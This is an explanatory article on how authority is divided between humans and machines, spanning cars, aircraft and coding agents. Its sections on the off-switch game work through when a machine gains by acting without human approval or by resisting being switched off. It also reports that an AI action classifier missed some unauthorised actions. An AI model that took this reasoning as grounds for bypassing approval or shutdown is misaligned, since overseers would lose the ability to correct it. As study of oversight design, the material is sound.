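# Who decides when a human and a machine share control: leader-follower designs and joint decision-making

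## What is divided when a human and a machine decide together

Human-machine joint decision-making is the study and design of systems in which a person and an automated system work on the same task and both can choose what happens next. A driver and a car's software may each pick a lane, and a rescue worker and a robot may each pick a way through the rubble. When their choices differ, some rule has to settle which one goes ahead. Engineers have tried different rules: the person decides, the machine decides, the machine only advises, control passes back and forth, both act on the controls at once, or the two negotiate until one gives way.

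The question grew out of the limits of full automation. For decades engineers tried to take people out of the process, but mostly ended up with a person supervising a machine. People who only supervise lose track of the situation and react poorly when the automation falters, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. One response was to bring the person back as a working partner. *Human-Machine Cooperative Decision Making* (Rothfuß, 2022), an engineering thesis from Karlsruhe, extends that work to designs in which the machine has an equal say. Much of the vocabulary for classifying the designs comes from this thesis.

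### Authority, ability, control and responsibility

Designers have to distinguish authority, ability, control and responsibility, which everyday speech often confuses. Authority is the right to have one's choice carried out. Ability is the capacity to choose and act well. Control is the influence a partner actually exerts on the vehicle or robot. Responsibility is having to answer for the result. Rothfuß leaves responsibility aside as a matter of liability and defines ability more narrowly, as being able to do a task unaided, regardless of quality. The definition here includes quality because it is needed to compare two decision-makers.

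A case adapted from the thesis shows how authority, ability, control and responsibility can be split between a human and a machine. A highly automated car approaches a junction. The software steers and brakes, while the driver picks manoeuvres on a touchpad. Other vehicles have reported by radio that traffic is at a standstill beyond the left turn. The driver, unaware of this, presses "left", and the car turns left without the driver touching the wheel. The driver has the authority, but the machine has more ability to make this choice because it has better information, and it has nearly all the control because its software turns the wheel. If the car hits a cyclist during the turn, the driver has traditionally been held responsible under road traffic law.

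If slush covers the car's sensors, ability shifts to the driver, but authority stays where it was. Ability usually shifts with weather, information and attention, while authority tends to stay where a legislator or designer put it. Rothfuß notes that in driver assistance the law mostly ranks the human higher, though electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, outranks the driver.

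Ideally nobody would hold authority without the ability to use it, or responsibility without the authority to act on it. Some designs break this principle on purpose. For example, a car that brakes by itself in an emergency may still let the driver cancel the braking, even when the driver reacts more slowly than the car, because its designers had a legal duty to keep the driver in command. In *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues add autonomy and accountability to ability, authority and responsibility, and relate all five to "meaningful human control", the idea that people should keep real command over automated systems.

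### Which part of the task, and when

No single answer to "who decides?" covers a whole car journey, because driving involves decisions of very different sizes. Rothfuß distinguishes four levels: decomposition, which is working out which manoeuvres are possible, such as turning left or overtaking; decision, which is choosing one of them; trajectory, which is planning a path for it; and action, which is moving the wheel and pedals. The result at each level becomes a requirement for the level below, and feedback on success or failure passes back up. Who has authority can differ from level to level. Under "conduct-by-wire", a concept for highly automated cars, the driver chooses manoeuvres and the car keeps itself stable on the road.

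Layer models like this are common, but Rothfuß acknowledges that the established ones lack evidence that the layers exist. They are still useful for classifying designs and for finding the source of a disagreement, which may appear on a different layer from the one where it began. If a driver and the software turn the steering wheel in opposite directions, they have probably chosen different sides on which to pass an obstacle. This is hard to resolve through the wheel, because physical forces carry little information and each side has to guess what the other's push means. A display or touchpad can carry more, but designers have to add one.

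Control arrangements also differ in timing. In shared control, both partners act on the same controls at the same time. In traded control, also called authority switching, they take turns. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, credit the two terms to work from the 1970s but swap their definitions.

Partners can also split a task into subtasks. With adaptive cruise control, for example, the car manages speed and the driver steers. Musić and Hirche call this arrangement complementary in their 2017 survey, *Control sharing in human-robot team interaction*. In an overlapping arrangement, human and machine inputs merge in a single subtask. Separate subtasks can still conflict. In the robot teams they survey, the operator typically moves the group as a whole while each robot avoids obstacles by itself, and sometimes the robots cannot do both.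 One of the controllers in the survey then puts the operator's command ahead of avoiding the obstacle. This is a disagreement rule because it settles what happens when human and machine prefer different options, even though it appears in the design only as an order of priority among subtasks.

### What levels of automation leave out

The best-known way to describe how people and machines divide labour is a scale of levels of automation. It goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. In the ten-step version that Musić and Hirche reproduce, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one action, at level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes within a limited time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and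 at level 10 it does everything on its own.

A single number for the level of automation is a crude description of a system with several functions, so *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different level. A car might collect and analyse nearly all the traffic data and still leave the choice of lane to the driver. Musić and Hirche report a preference for roughly this pattern, because people who hand over decisions tend to lose skill and grow complacent.

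Such scales mostly leave out the disagreement rule. Levels 5 and 6 do imply one, since the person's refusal or veto stands, and at level 6 the computer's choice goes ahead if the person doesn't respond in time. At level 7, however, the computer acts before telling the person, and the scale doesn't specify what happens if the person objects. It also has no level for two partners who can each change the outcome but can't overrule each other. A system in the middle of the scale might take turns, average two steering commands or negotiate, and these methods work very differently in a dispute. *Conflicts in Human-Machine Systems as an Intersection of Bio- and Technosphere* describes such disputes as likely to become more common as machines become more intelligent, and lists arbitration and mediation among the key concepts for resolving them.

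### Six ways to divide authority

Rothfuß sorts the research on joint decisions into four categories by how much authority the machine gets. In a leader-follower design, one partner, nearly always the human, makes the final decision, and the other can at most propose. In decision support, the machine informs or recommends and the human decides. Under dynamic authority, the machine gains authority while its choices match the human's and loses it when the human opposes them. Under equal authority, both have the same right to act; the Karlsruhe term for this is "emancipated" cooperation. The human can still shut the machine down, but cannot simply overrule it and carry on.

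These categories are less distinct when compared by their rule for settling disagreements. The human wins a lasting disagreement in leader-follower designs as engineers usually build them, in most decision support, and in the dynamic designs of the thesis. One robot in the decision-support group is an exception. It takes its directions from the operator's brain signals, and because those arrive slowly, the automation makes the final choice of direction. In the equal-authority group, one robot controller stops opposing the human after a fixed time, so the human ends up leading.

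Two designs need a place of their own. One is machine lead. It is rare, but Inagaki and Sheridan argue that the familiar demand for final human authority is correct only in some contexts, because human capabilities are limited. The other is simultaneous control, in which no one "wins" in the ordinary sense. The simplest version, as Wang and colleagues write it, is a weighted average:

*u* = λ*u*ₕ + (1 − λ)*u*ₘ

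Here *u*ₕ is the human's command, *u*ₘ is the machine's, and *u* is the command that reaches the vehicle. The human has full control when λ = 1 and the machine does when λ = 0, and the weight can be fixed or change from moment to moment. An average makes sense for how hard to steer, but not for which side of a tree to pass. If one steers left and the other right, an equal blend can send the vehicle into the tree. Musić and Hirche cite a proof that blending two safe commands in this way can produce an unsafe one.

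| Design | What settles a disagreement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human lead | The human's choice | The driver selects every manoeuvre |
| Machine lead | The machine's choice | Stability control brakes a wheel in a skid |
| Decision support | The human's choice, after advice | An assistant proposes a speed for merging |
| Authority switching | The choice of whoever has control at the time | The car selects manoeuvres while the driver is distracted |
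| Shared control | The combined effect of both inputs | Driver and software both turn the steering wheel |
| Equal authority | A process in which either may give way | Driver and car negotiate the next turn |

### A hundred decisions

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A driver and a car face 100 decisions, each with one right and one wrong option. Deciding alone, the driver would be right in 80 and the car in 90. Their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Both are right in 72 cases (0.8 × 0.9 × 100) and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the remaining 26, where the car is right in 18 and the driver in 8.

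A disagreement rule can do nothing about the 2 shared mistakes, and it has no need to touch the 72. Everything turns on the 26. If the driver always has the last word, the pair gets 72 + 8 = 80 right. If the car has it, they get 90. Tossing a coin over each disagreement gives 85 on average. More generally, if the right partner prevails in a share *q* of the disagreements, the number of correct decisions is

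72 + 26*q*

Human lead corresponds to a *q* of about 0.31, a coin toss to 0.5 and machine lead to about 0.69. A joint process therefore needs a *q* above 0.69 to improve on obeying the car. A process with *q* = 0.6 is better than chance and better than the driver alone, but it still makes over two fewer correct decisions in a hundred than machine lead. Perfect sorting would make 98 correct decisions in a hundred.

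Another way to derive the bar is to start from machine lead and let the driver win some of the disputes. Each win adds one correct decision if the driver was right and removes one if the driver was wrong, so the change helps only if the driver is right in more than half of the disputes the driver wins. The driver is right in only 8 of the 26 disputes. If the driver prevails in 6 of those 8 and in 4 of the other 18, the total number of correct decisions rises from 90 to 92. If the driver prevails in 4 of the 8 and 6 of the 18, it falls to 88. The result depends on how well the process distinguishes good objections from bad ones, for example by the driver's confidence or the information behind the objection.

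The gap in ability also matters a great deal. If both partners were right in 90 of 100 cases, with independent errors, they would disagree in 18 and each would be right in 9 of those. Following either partner would give 90 correct decisions, and any way of settling the disagreements that was better than a coin toss would give more. Rothfuß argues for equal authority in roughly this situation, where the partners decide about equally well and know different things.

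Independent errors are also more plausible when the partners know different things. A car with radio reports and a driver looking at the street will often go wrong for different reasons, while a camera and a driver both facing a low sun will go wrong together. Such correlated errors don't change the scores of the simple rules, which are still 80 for human lead, 90 for machine lead and 85 for the coin, but they reduce the room for improvement. If both partners are wrong in *b* of the 100 cases, they disagree in 30 − 2*b*, and no way of settling disputes can get more than 100 − *b* right.

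| Both wrong | Disagreements | Car right | Driver right | *q* needed to beat machine lead | Best possible total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | above 0.67 | 100 |
| 2 (independent errors) | 26 | 18 | 8 | above 0.69 | 98 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 5 | above 0.75 | 95 |
| 8 | 14 | 12 | 2 | above 0.86 | 92 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | impossible | 90 |

In the last row, the driver makes every mistake the car makes and ten more. The driver's objections are therefore always wrong, and no joint process can do better than following the car's decision every time.

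## The human leads and the machine follows

Most machines that people work with leave the final decision to the person, even though this can lead to more mistakes. If a driver who is right 80 times in 100 always makes the final decision in a car that is right 90 times, the pair makes ten fewer correct decisions than if the car decided. Many designers who prefer to leave the decision to the person know that the machine may judge better, but their reasons are largely about things other than the number of correct decisions.

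### Why put the person in command

The best-known version of the case comes from aviation. By the 1980s computers could fly an airliner for most of its route, and crews sometimes lost track of what the computers were doing. In *Human-centered aircraft automation*, the NASA researcher Billings (1991) looked for ways to make automation as useful as possible to pilots "without compromising human authority". Billings argued that pilots have to be in command because they answer for the safety of the flight. To be in command they have to take part in the process, which requires knowing what the automation is doing and what it will do next. An override switch is therefore not enough for a pilot who has no idea of the autopilot's next move. Billings (1996) returned to the subject in *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, drawing on experience with highly automated aircraft, including many incidents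 and a few serious accidents.

Later writers add that people know things the machine doesn't. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review robot arms and other aids that disabled people control with muscle or brain signals. They want the human to lead because machines often lack common sense and a grasp of human values. The leader sets goals, makes the strategic choices and monitors the machine, which handles most of the fine movement. For some of these choices, the machine can't be the better judge even in principle. If a robot arm reaches for the tea when its user wanted the water, the arm is wrong because the user's wish determines which cup is correct.

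Farhadi and colleagues also expect people to accept a machine more readily if they still feel they are the ones acting. They warn that systems that often override users without a clear reason frustrate them and lose their trust.

A design in which the human leads is also simple to build. The rule for disagreements fits in one line of code, and the machine doesn't need to model why the person objects. Billings counted simplicity among the "cornerstones of automation design", a line that Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* quotes with approval. Responsibility is also easy to assign, at least where the machine does only what the person commands. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, gives the example of surgical robots, which mostly reproduce the surgeon's own movements. The surgeon can override them at any moment and is responsible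 for the operation.

### Acting after consent, or unless vetoed

Once a machine can start actions by itself, its designer has to decide what it does when the person doesn't respond. In a consent design (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale), the machine waits for approval, while in a veto design (level 6) it goes ahead unless the person objects. Both designs give the same result if the person always answers in time.

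Cars now on sale use both designs. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) governs systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises. It comes from UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets vehicle rules for Europe and many countries beyond it. A lane change by consent works roughly as follows. When the car finds a reason to change lanes, such as a slow lorry ahead, it shows the driver at least a visual signal and leaves time for an answer. If no answer comes, or if the car is currently warning the driver to pay attention, it stays in its lane. If the driver agrees, the car moves over only after checking again that the next lane is free and that the reason still holds, so the driver's consent does not guarantee the lane change.

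BMW Group (2025) describes a version of this in its iX3. On motorways, the driver may let go of the wheel at up to 130 km/h. The car suggests lane changes at junctions and exits, and the driver confirms them by glancing in the wing mirror. A careful driver would look there anyway before changing lanes, so the glance serves as both consent and a safety check, but it is also easy to make out of habit.

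In the veto version, which the regulation classes as a "system-initiated manoeuvre", the driver gets enough notice to react and can stop the car's move by steering, braking or accelerating. The veto's usefulness depends on the length of the notice. A driver who needs three seconds to understand what the car is about to do, but gets only two, cannot make an informed decision in time.

The regulation has moved from consent towards veto in about two years. The original text, in force since September 2024, mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres but left their requirements blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, regulators have since agreed to delete those mentions from the original version to avoid misreadings. A first set of amendments allowed such manoeuvres and exempted some cars from reminding drivers to hold the wheel, as GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises.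 It became binding on 26 September 2025, under a notice from the United Nations (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) explains that a second set covers system-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* records its adoption.

Two delegations had doubts about the second set of amendments. Norway's representative thought the changes might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The head of the drafting group replied that each round added new uses rather than fixing safety defects, which explains the pace of amendment but doesn't answer China's question.

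Coding agents, programs that write software and run commands on a user's computer, also began with consent. By default, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked before running a command or changing a file, according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Many users have since moved towards a veto arrangement. Anthropic examined millions of interactions, and according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step but interrupt it more often when something looks odd. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports from the same research that users with fewer than 50 sessions approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

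### The off-switch game

There is also a formal argument that a machine whose aim is to benefit a person should, by its own reasoning, let that person stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a robot whose only aim is to benefit a human, but which is unsure whether a particular action would do so. The robot can take the action without consulting the human, switch itself off, or wait and let the human either permit the action or switch the robot off.

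Let *U* be the value of the action to the human, with 0 for switching off. A perfectly rational human who knows *U* permits the action when *U* is positive and stops it otherwise. The robot's gain from waiting, compared with its best choice alone, is

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E is the average over the robot's uncertainty. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad.

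Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. Waiting for a perfect judge is worth 6, because the judge blocks every bad action, which makes its value 0 instead of −10. A judge who is right 80% of the time lets through 80% of the good actions and 20% of the bad ones, so waiting is worth 4.8 − 0.8 = 4. If the judge is right only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, the same as acting alone.

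When the stakes are equal, as they are here, and the action is good with probability *g* and the judge is right with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10(*g* + *p* − 1) and acting is worth 10(2*g* − 1). Waiting is therefore worth 10(*p* − *g*) more than acting. A machine that is more likely than not to be right should wait only if the judge is more reliable than its own best guess.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting alone | Waiting, perfect judge | Waiting, judge right 80% | Waiting, judge right 60% |
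|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

The third row has the same accuracies as the driver and car above, 80% and 90%, and the machine does better without asking the human. So the argument supports human lead only while the machine's confidence in its own choice is lower than the human's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance that the original result requires. A robot that is very certain, and knows that the human is irrational, has less reason to let itself be switched off, while one that is very uncertain defers so readily that it is of little use.

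A defender of human lead can answer that the machine's confidence may be wrong. Suppose the machine estimates its chance of being right at 95%, and the human judge is right 80% of the time. If the estimate is correct, forcing the machine to wait lowers the expected payoff by 1.5. If its real chance is 60%, forcing it to wait raises the expected payoff by 2. Forced waiting is therefore worthwhile if the designer thinks it at least about 43% likely that the machine is overconfident in this way, and the threshold is lower when a bad action would do more harm than a good one does good. I find this the stronger argument for human lead because it doesn't rely on the machine's estimate of its own accuracy.

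We can use the same numbers to choose between consent and veto. Suppose the judge is perfect but answers only half the time. For the action that is good with probability 0.6, consent is worth 3 and veto is worth 4, because the unanswered cases still have a positive value on average. If the probability is 0.4, consent is worth 2 and veto is worth 1. Treating silence as a yes makes sense for actions that would be worth taking unchecked, provided the veto design doesn't make people answer less often.

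Later work drops the assumption that the human sees everything that matters. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the machine each observe only part of the situation. A machine can always defer to a fully informed, perfectly rational human, but deferring has no benefit if the machine already observes everything the human does. Giving the human more information can even make the machine defer less. For example, a car might gain a warning light that tells the driver of danger in the next lane. The driver now cancels lane changes whenever the light is on, which is usually right. In heavy rain, though, the car can detect that spray has set the light off falsely, so it may now serve the driver better by changing lanes without asking.

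*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to repeated choices. At each step the machine acts or asks, and the human chooses whether to oversee. The original game is the special case in which the human always oversees and can only permit the action or shut the machine down. In the extended game, the machine learns from rewards when to ask and can learn to act alone where that is safe, which would spare the human needless questions.

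### Supervisors who lose the thread

In all these models, the judge's accuracy is fixed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation reduces that accuracy. Engineers automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check the machine and take over when it fails. The person's skills fade without practice, yet takeovers are needed in unusual situations that demand more skill than normal. People also can't keep watching closely for long when almost nothing happens.

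Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in 1995 with a navigation task and a computer adviser. The conditions ranged from manual work to full automation, including one in which the computer needed the person's consent to act and one in which it acted unless the person vetoed it. When the adviser failed, people who had worked with full automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide, while the losses were smaller at intermediate levels. Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014 and also found that more automation generally helped while it worked and hurt when it failed. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) did not find that trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator, so the size of the problem may depend on the task and on training.

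Billings would keep the person involved, and a consent design does this better than a veto design because nothing happens until the person decides. UNECE relies on monitoring instead. The car has to check that the driver's hands are on the wheel or eyes on the road, warn the driver if they aren't, and finally stop. UNECE accepts in the regulation's introduction that drivers are tempted to supervise less as systems improve, and that the monitoring can't directly detect when a driver's mind wanders.

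In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objects mainly to that gap. It gives no crash figures for the new systems and complains that the EU has no central agency to collect them.

### When approval becomes routine

Asking for consent keeps people involved only if they consider the question. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore tested 1,053 paid testers by replacing one prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

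In the off-switch example, a judge who allows every good action and stops 13.6% of the bad ones raises the value from 2 to about 2.5, out of a possible 6. The interruptions are worthwhile only if this small gain outweighs the burden they impose.

The company also ran the same commands through a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937 of them. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so combining the two would have raised the total only to 943. But the testers were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and people guarding their own projects might check more carefully.

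Anthropic made the classifier the default approver for new sessions on several plans from 14 August 2026. The user still sets the goal, and Claude Code goes back to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up" some code, for example, doesn't cover overwriting its history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

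Defenders of consent can point out that, according to the same company, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans come up less often and concern something the user cares about. This suggests asking fewer, larger questions, which also matches how Farhadi and colleagues describe the leader's job.

### Blame without control

Putting a human in the lead seems to make responsibility clear, but the person held responsible may have had little chance to change the outcome. Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a complex automated system, the nearest human operator can similarly take the blame, protecting the technology and its makers.

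In March 2018, for example, a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver behind the wheel killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors did not criminally charge Uber. The driver was at fault, but Uber had given the driver the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had described 35 years earlier. ETSC sees the same risk in the new driver-assistance rules, which let the car start manoeuvres but leave the driver responsible.

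One reply to Elish's objection is to spread responsibility along with control. Calvert builds on two conditions for meaningful human control. The system must respond to human reasons, and its actions must be traceable to at least one person who can exert control and bears moral responsibility. That person need not be the driver, because Calvert's framework includes designers and regulators, who also shape what an automated car does. This answers the objection only if courts and companies treat designers and regulators as responsible too, and it gives up some of the simplicity that made having the human lead attractive.

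European law mostly requires that a human be able to step in. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. A design that gives the human a veto can satisfy these requirements. The Act requires something closer to consent for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from cameras. Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties largely don't apply to cars because the EU regulates them through vehicle approval.

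The duties for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations that use such systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which answers part of Elish's objection. Much will depend on how regulators interpret "effectively", since Anthropic's testers could refuse the dangerous commands but mostly approved them.

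## The machine has the last word in defined situations

Engineers give the machine the last word in certain emergencies. A pilot who has passed out, for example, can neither approve nor veto an action. If the aircraft is diving, a design that requires the pilot's consent lets it crash, and one that waits for a veto may use up the seconds needed to pull out. The machine usually has authority over only one kind of danger, and it takes over without the notice that a planned handover gives. In one condition of the Karlsruhe driving experiment, however, the machine led throughout.

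### Acting instead of warning

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) make the case with two driving examples. In one, the car ahead brakes hard and a distracted driver does nothing. In the other, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up from behind. The computer could warn the driver, or it could brake or block the lane change itself. People need time to interpret a warning and don't always heed it, and even a driver who understands the situation perfectly may have too little time to act.

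In the braking example, a warning prevents the collision with probability *s* × *b* × *r*, where *s* is the chance that the computer recognises the danger, *b* the chance that it correctly detects that the driver isn't braking, and *r* the chance that the driver responds in time. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's response, so it prevents the collision with probability *s* × *b*. With the invented values *s* = 0.95, *b* = 0.98 and *r* = 0.7, automatic braking prevents about 93 collisions in 100 and a warning prevents about 65.

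False warnings and false braking are equally likely because both come from the same misreading of the traffic. A needless warning annoys the driver and erodes trust, but needless emergency braking can cause a rear-end collision. The computer can reduce these errors by observing for longer before it responds. The delay suits automatic braking better than warnings, because a late warning leaves the driver less time to react.

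Inagaki and Sheridan compare two ways of blocking a driver's lane change. Hard protection ignores the driver's steering for a while, whereas soft protection stiffens the steering wheel but lets the driver push through. Hard protection prevents more accidents because it works even if the driver persists. But when the computer is wrong, hard protection blocks a safe lane change, while soft protection only makes it take some extra effort. In simulator experiments that Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai published in 2007 and 2008, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept hard protection, even though the computer never made a mistake.

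Machine-initiated braking is also hard to reconcile with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". An amendment in force since 2016 allows systems that meet international vehicle rules or that the driver can override or switch off.

### The cost of a false intervention

Inagaki and Sheridan compare probabilities but don't put costs on the outcomes. If we add costs, the machine should intervene when

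*pmL* > (1 − *p*)*c*

where *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, *m* is the probability that the person fails to act in time, *L* is the loss if nobody acts, and *c* is the cost of a false intervention. The left side is the average loss that the machine prevents, assuming that its intervention works and does no harm if the person was about to act anyway.

Suppose the hazard is real with probability 0.3, the loss is 100, and the person fails to act in time with probability 0.7. Intervening prevents an average loss of 0.3 × 0.7 × 100 = 21. There is no hazard with probability 0.7, so if a false intervention causes a loss of 10, the expected loss from intervening is 0.7 × 10 = 7, and the machine should act. If a false intervention causes a loss of 40, the expected loss is 28, and the machine should hold back, even though the person would probably fail to respond to a real hazard in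 time. The expected loss equals the loss prevented when a false intervention causes a loss of 30.

The machine can also act at a lower probability when a false intervention does less harm. With the other numbers unchanged, *p* must be above 0.125 if a false intervention causes a loss of 10, and above about 0.36 if the loss is 40. An overconfident machine will sometimes intervene when it shouldn't. If it estimates *p* at 0.5 when the true value is 0.3, and a false intervention causes a loss of 40, it will intervene and lose 7 on average each time.

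Waiting can remove much of this disadvantage. Suppose the machine can wait until it knows whether the hazard is real and still prevent the loss. It then intervenes only if the hazard is real and the person has done nothing. This keeps the whole saving of 21 without any losses from false alarms, and the person has had the chance to act first. Machine authority is therefore easiest to justify where the sensors are nearly always right by the last moment and a last-moment manoeuvre still works.

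### Skids and flight limits

Electronic stability control comes close to meeting those conditions. It compares where the driver is steering with how the car is actually turning. If the two differ too much, it brakes individual wheels, which a driver with one brake pedal can't do. It still takes the intended direction from the steering wheel, so if the driver steers towards a ditch, the system helps the car go there.

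The US road safety agency NHTSA made electronic stability control compulsory for cars and light trucks in a 2007 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*. Manufacturers may fit an off switch, but under a later amendment, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, the system must normally come back on when the driver restarts the car, except in low-range four-wheel drive. Drivers can therefore turn the system off in advance but have no practical way to overrule it during a skid.

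NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) estimates that the system saved 1,949 lives in the United States in 2015 and just over 7,000 across the five years. The estimates are based on the system's measured effectiveness, because prevented crashes can't be counted directly. Another NHTSA evaluation found that vehicles with the system had significantly fewer crashes that began with a rollover, after allowing for body type and speed.

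Many airliners have flight-envelope protection, a set of limits on how steeply they can bank or climb and how hard they can manoeuvre. Airbus and Boeing disagree about whether pilots should be able to exceed these limits. Airbus has used hard limits since the A320 entered service in 1988. In normal operation, the computers won't bank an A320 beyond 67 degrees or pull more than 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. Boeing chose soft limits for the 777. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, the control wheel becomes harder to turn, but the pilot can overcome the resistance.

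With hard limits, a pilot can pull back fully in an emergency without stalling. According to the US accident investigators, the NTSB, this protection let the captain do so when an A320 lost both engines over New York in 2009 and landed on the Hudson River. The same software weakened some of his last commands to raise the nose before touchdown. Supporters of soft limits point to a China Airlines 747 that fell out of control over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled about 5 g, damaged the aircraft and landed safely. A 2.5 g limit might have made that recovery impossible, but a limit on bank might have prevented the fall.

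Hard limits can also act on false data. In 2008, one of the three air data units on a Qantas A330 sent false readings, and the flight computers twice pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back on the sidestick and at first felt no response. The Australian investigators reported injuries to at least 110 passengers. In 2014, blocked sensors sent a Lufthansa A321 into a steep descent after takeoff from Bilbao. European regulators then told Airbus crews to get out of such a descent by switching off two of the three air data units, which removes the protection. Pilots can override Airbus's hard limits this way, but only if they know the procedure.

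### Ground-collision avoidance and autoland

Fighter pilots sometimes can't respond to a warning, because hard turns can make them lose consciousness or their sense of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, projects the jet's path over a digital map of the terrain. If that path leads into the ground, the system rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it.

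Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, ranks the design priorities: do no harm, don't impede the pilot's mission, and then prevent collisions. This order makes sense under the cost rule, because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and a needless pull-up could expose them to enemy fire or ruin an attack. Test pilots put a research F-16 through more than 2,500 automatic recoveries before the production version. Many pilots wanted the system. In Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight*, Skoog recalls them saying "Take me out of the loop," arguing that a pilot with only a split second left has obviously misunderstood the situation.

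The US Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16s in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of that year, but that the system saved two pilots within four months of its introduction. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a trainee from an allied country who lost consciousness in a turn and survived because the system pulled the jet up.

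AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count as 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. AFRL is the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of its Israeli division gave the higher figures as a minimum when announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Neither count includes needless pull-ups, which would also have to be counted to apply the cost rule.

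Other air forces are adopting Auto GCAS too. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it on two types of carrier jet. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that Taiwan plans to equip all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028. Lawmakers there had pressed for faster installation after an F-16V disappeared in January 2026. The air force said a computer failure could have caused that crash, so it isn't clear that Auto GCAS would have prevented it.

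Airlines have reduced the same kind of accident without taking control from the pilot. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, credits terrain warnings with a 98% fall in these airline accidents over two decades. A warning can work well when two alert pilots have time to respond. In the cost rule, it lowers *m*, the chance that nobody acts. If a warning cut *m* from 0.7 to 0.1 in the example above, automatic action would save only 3 more, less than the expected cost of even a minor false intervention.

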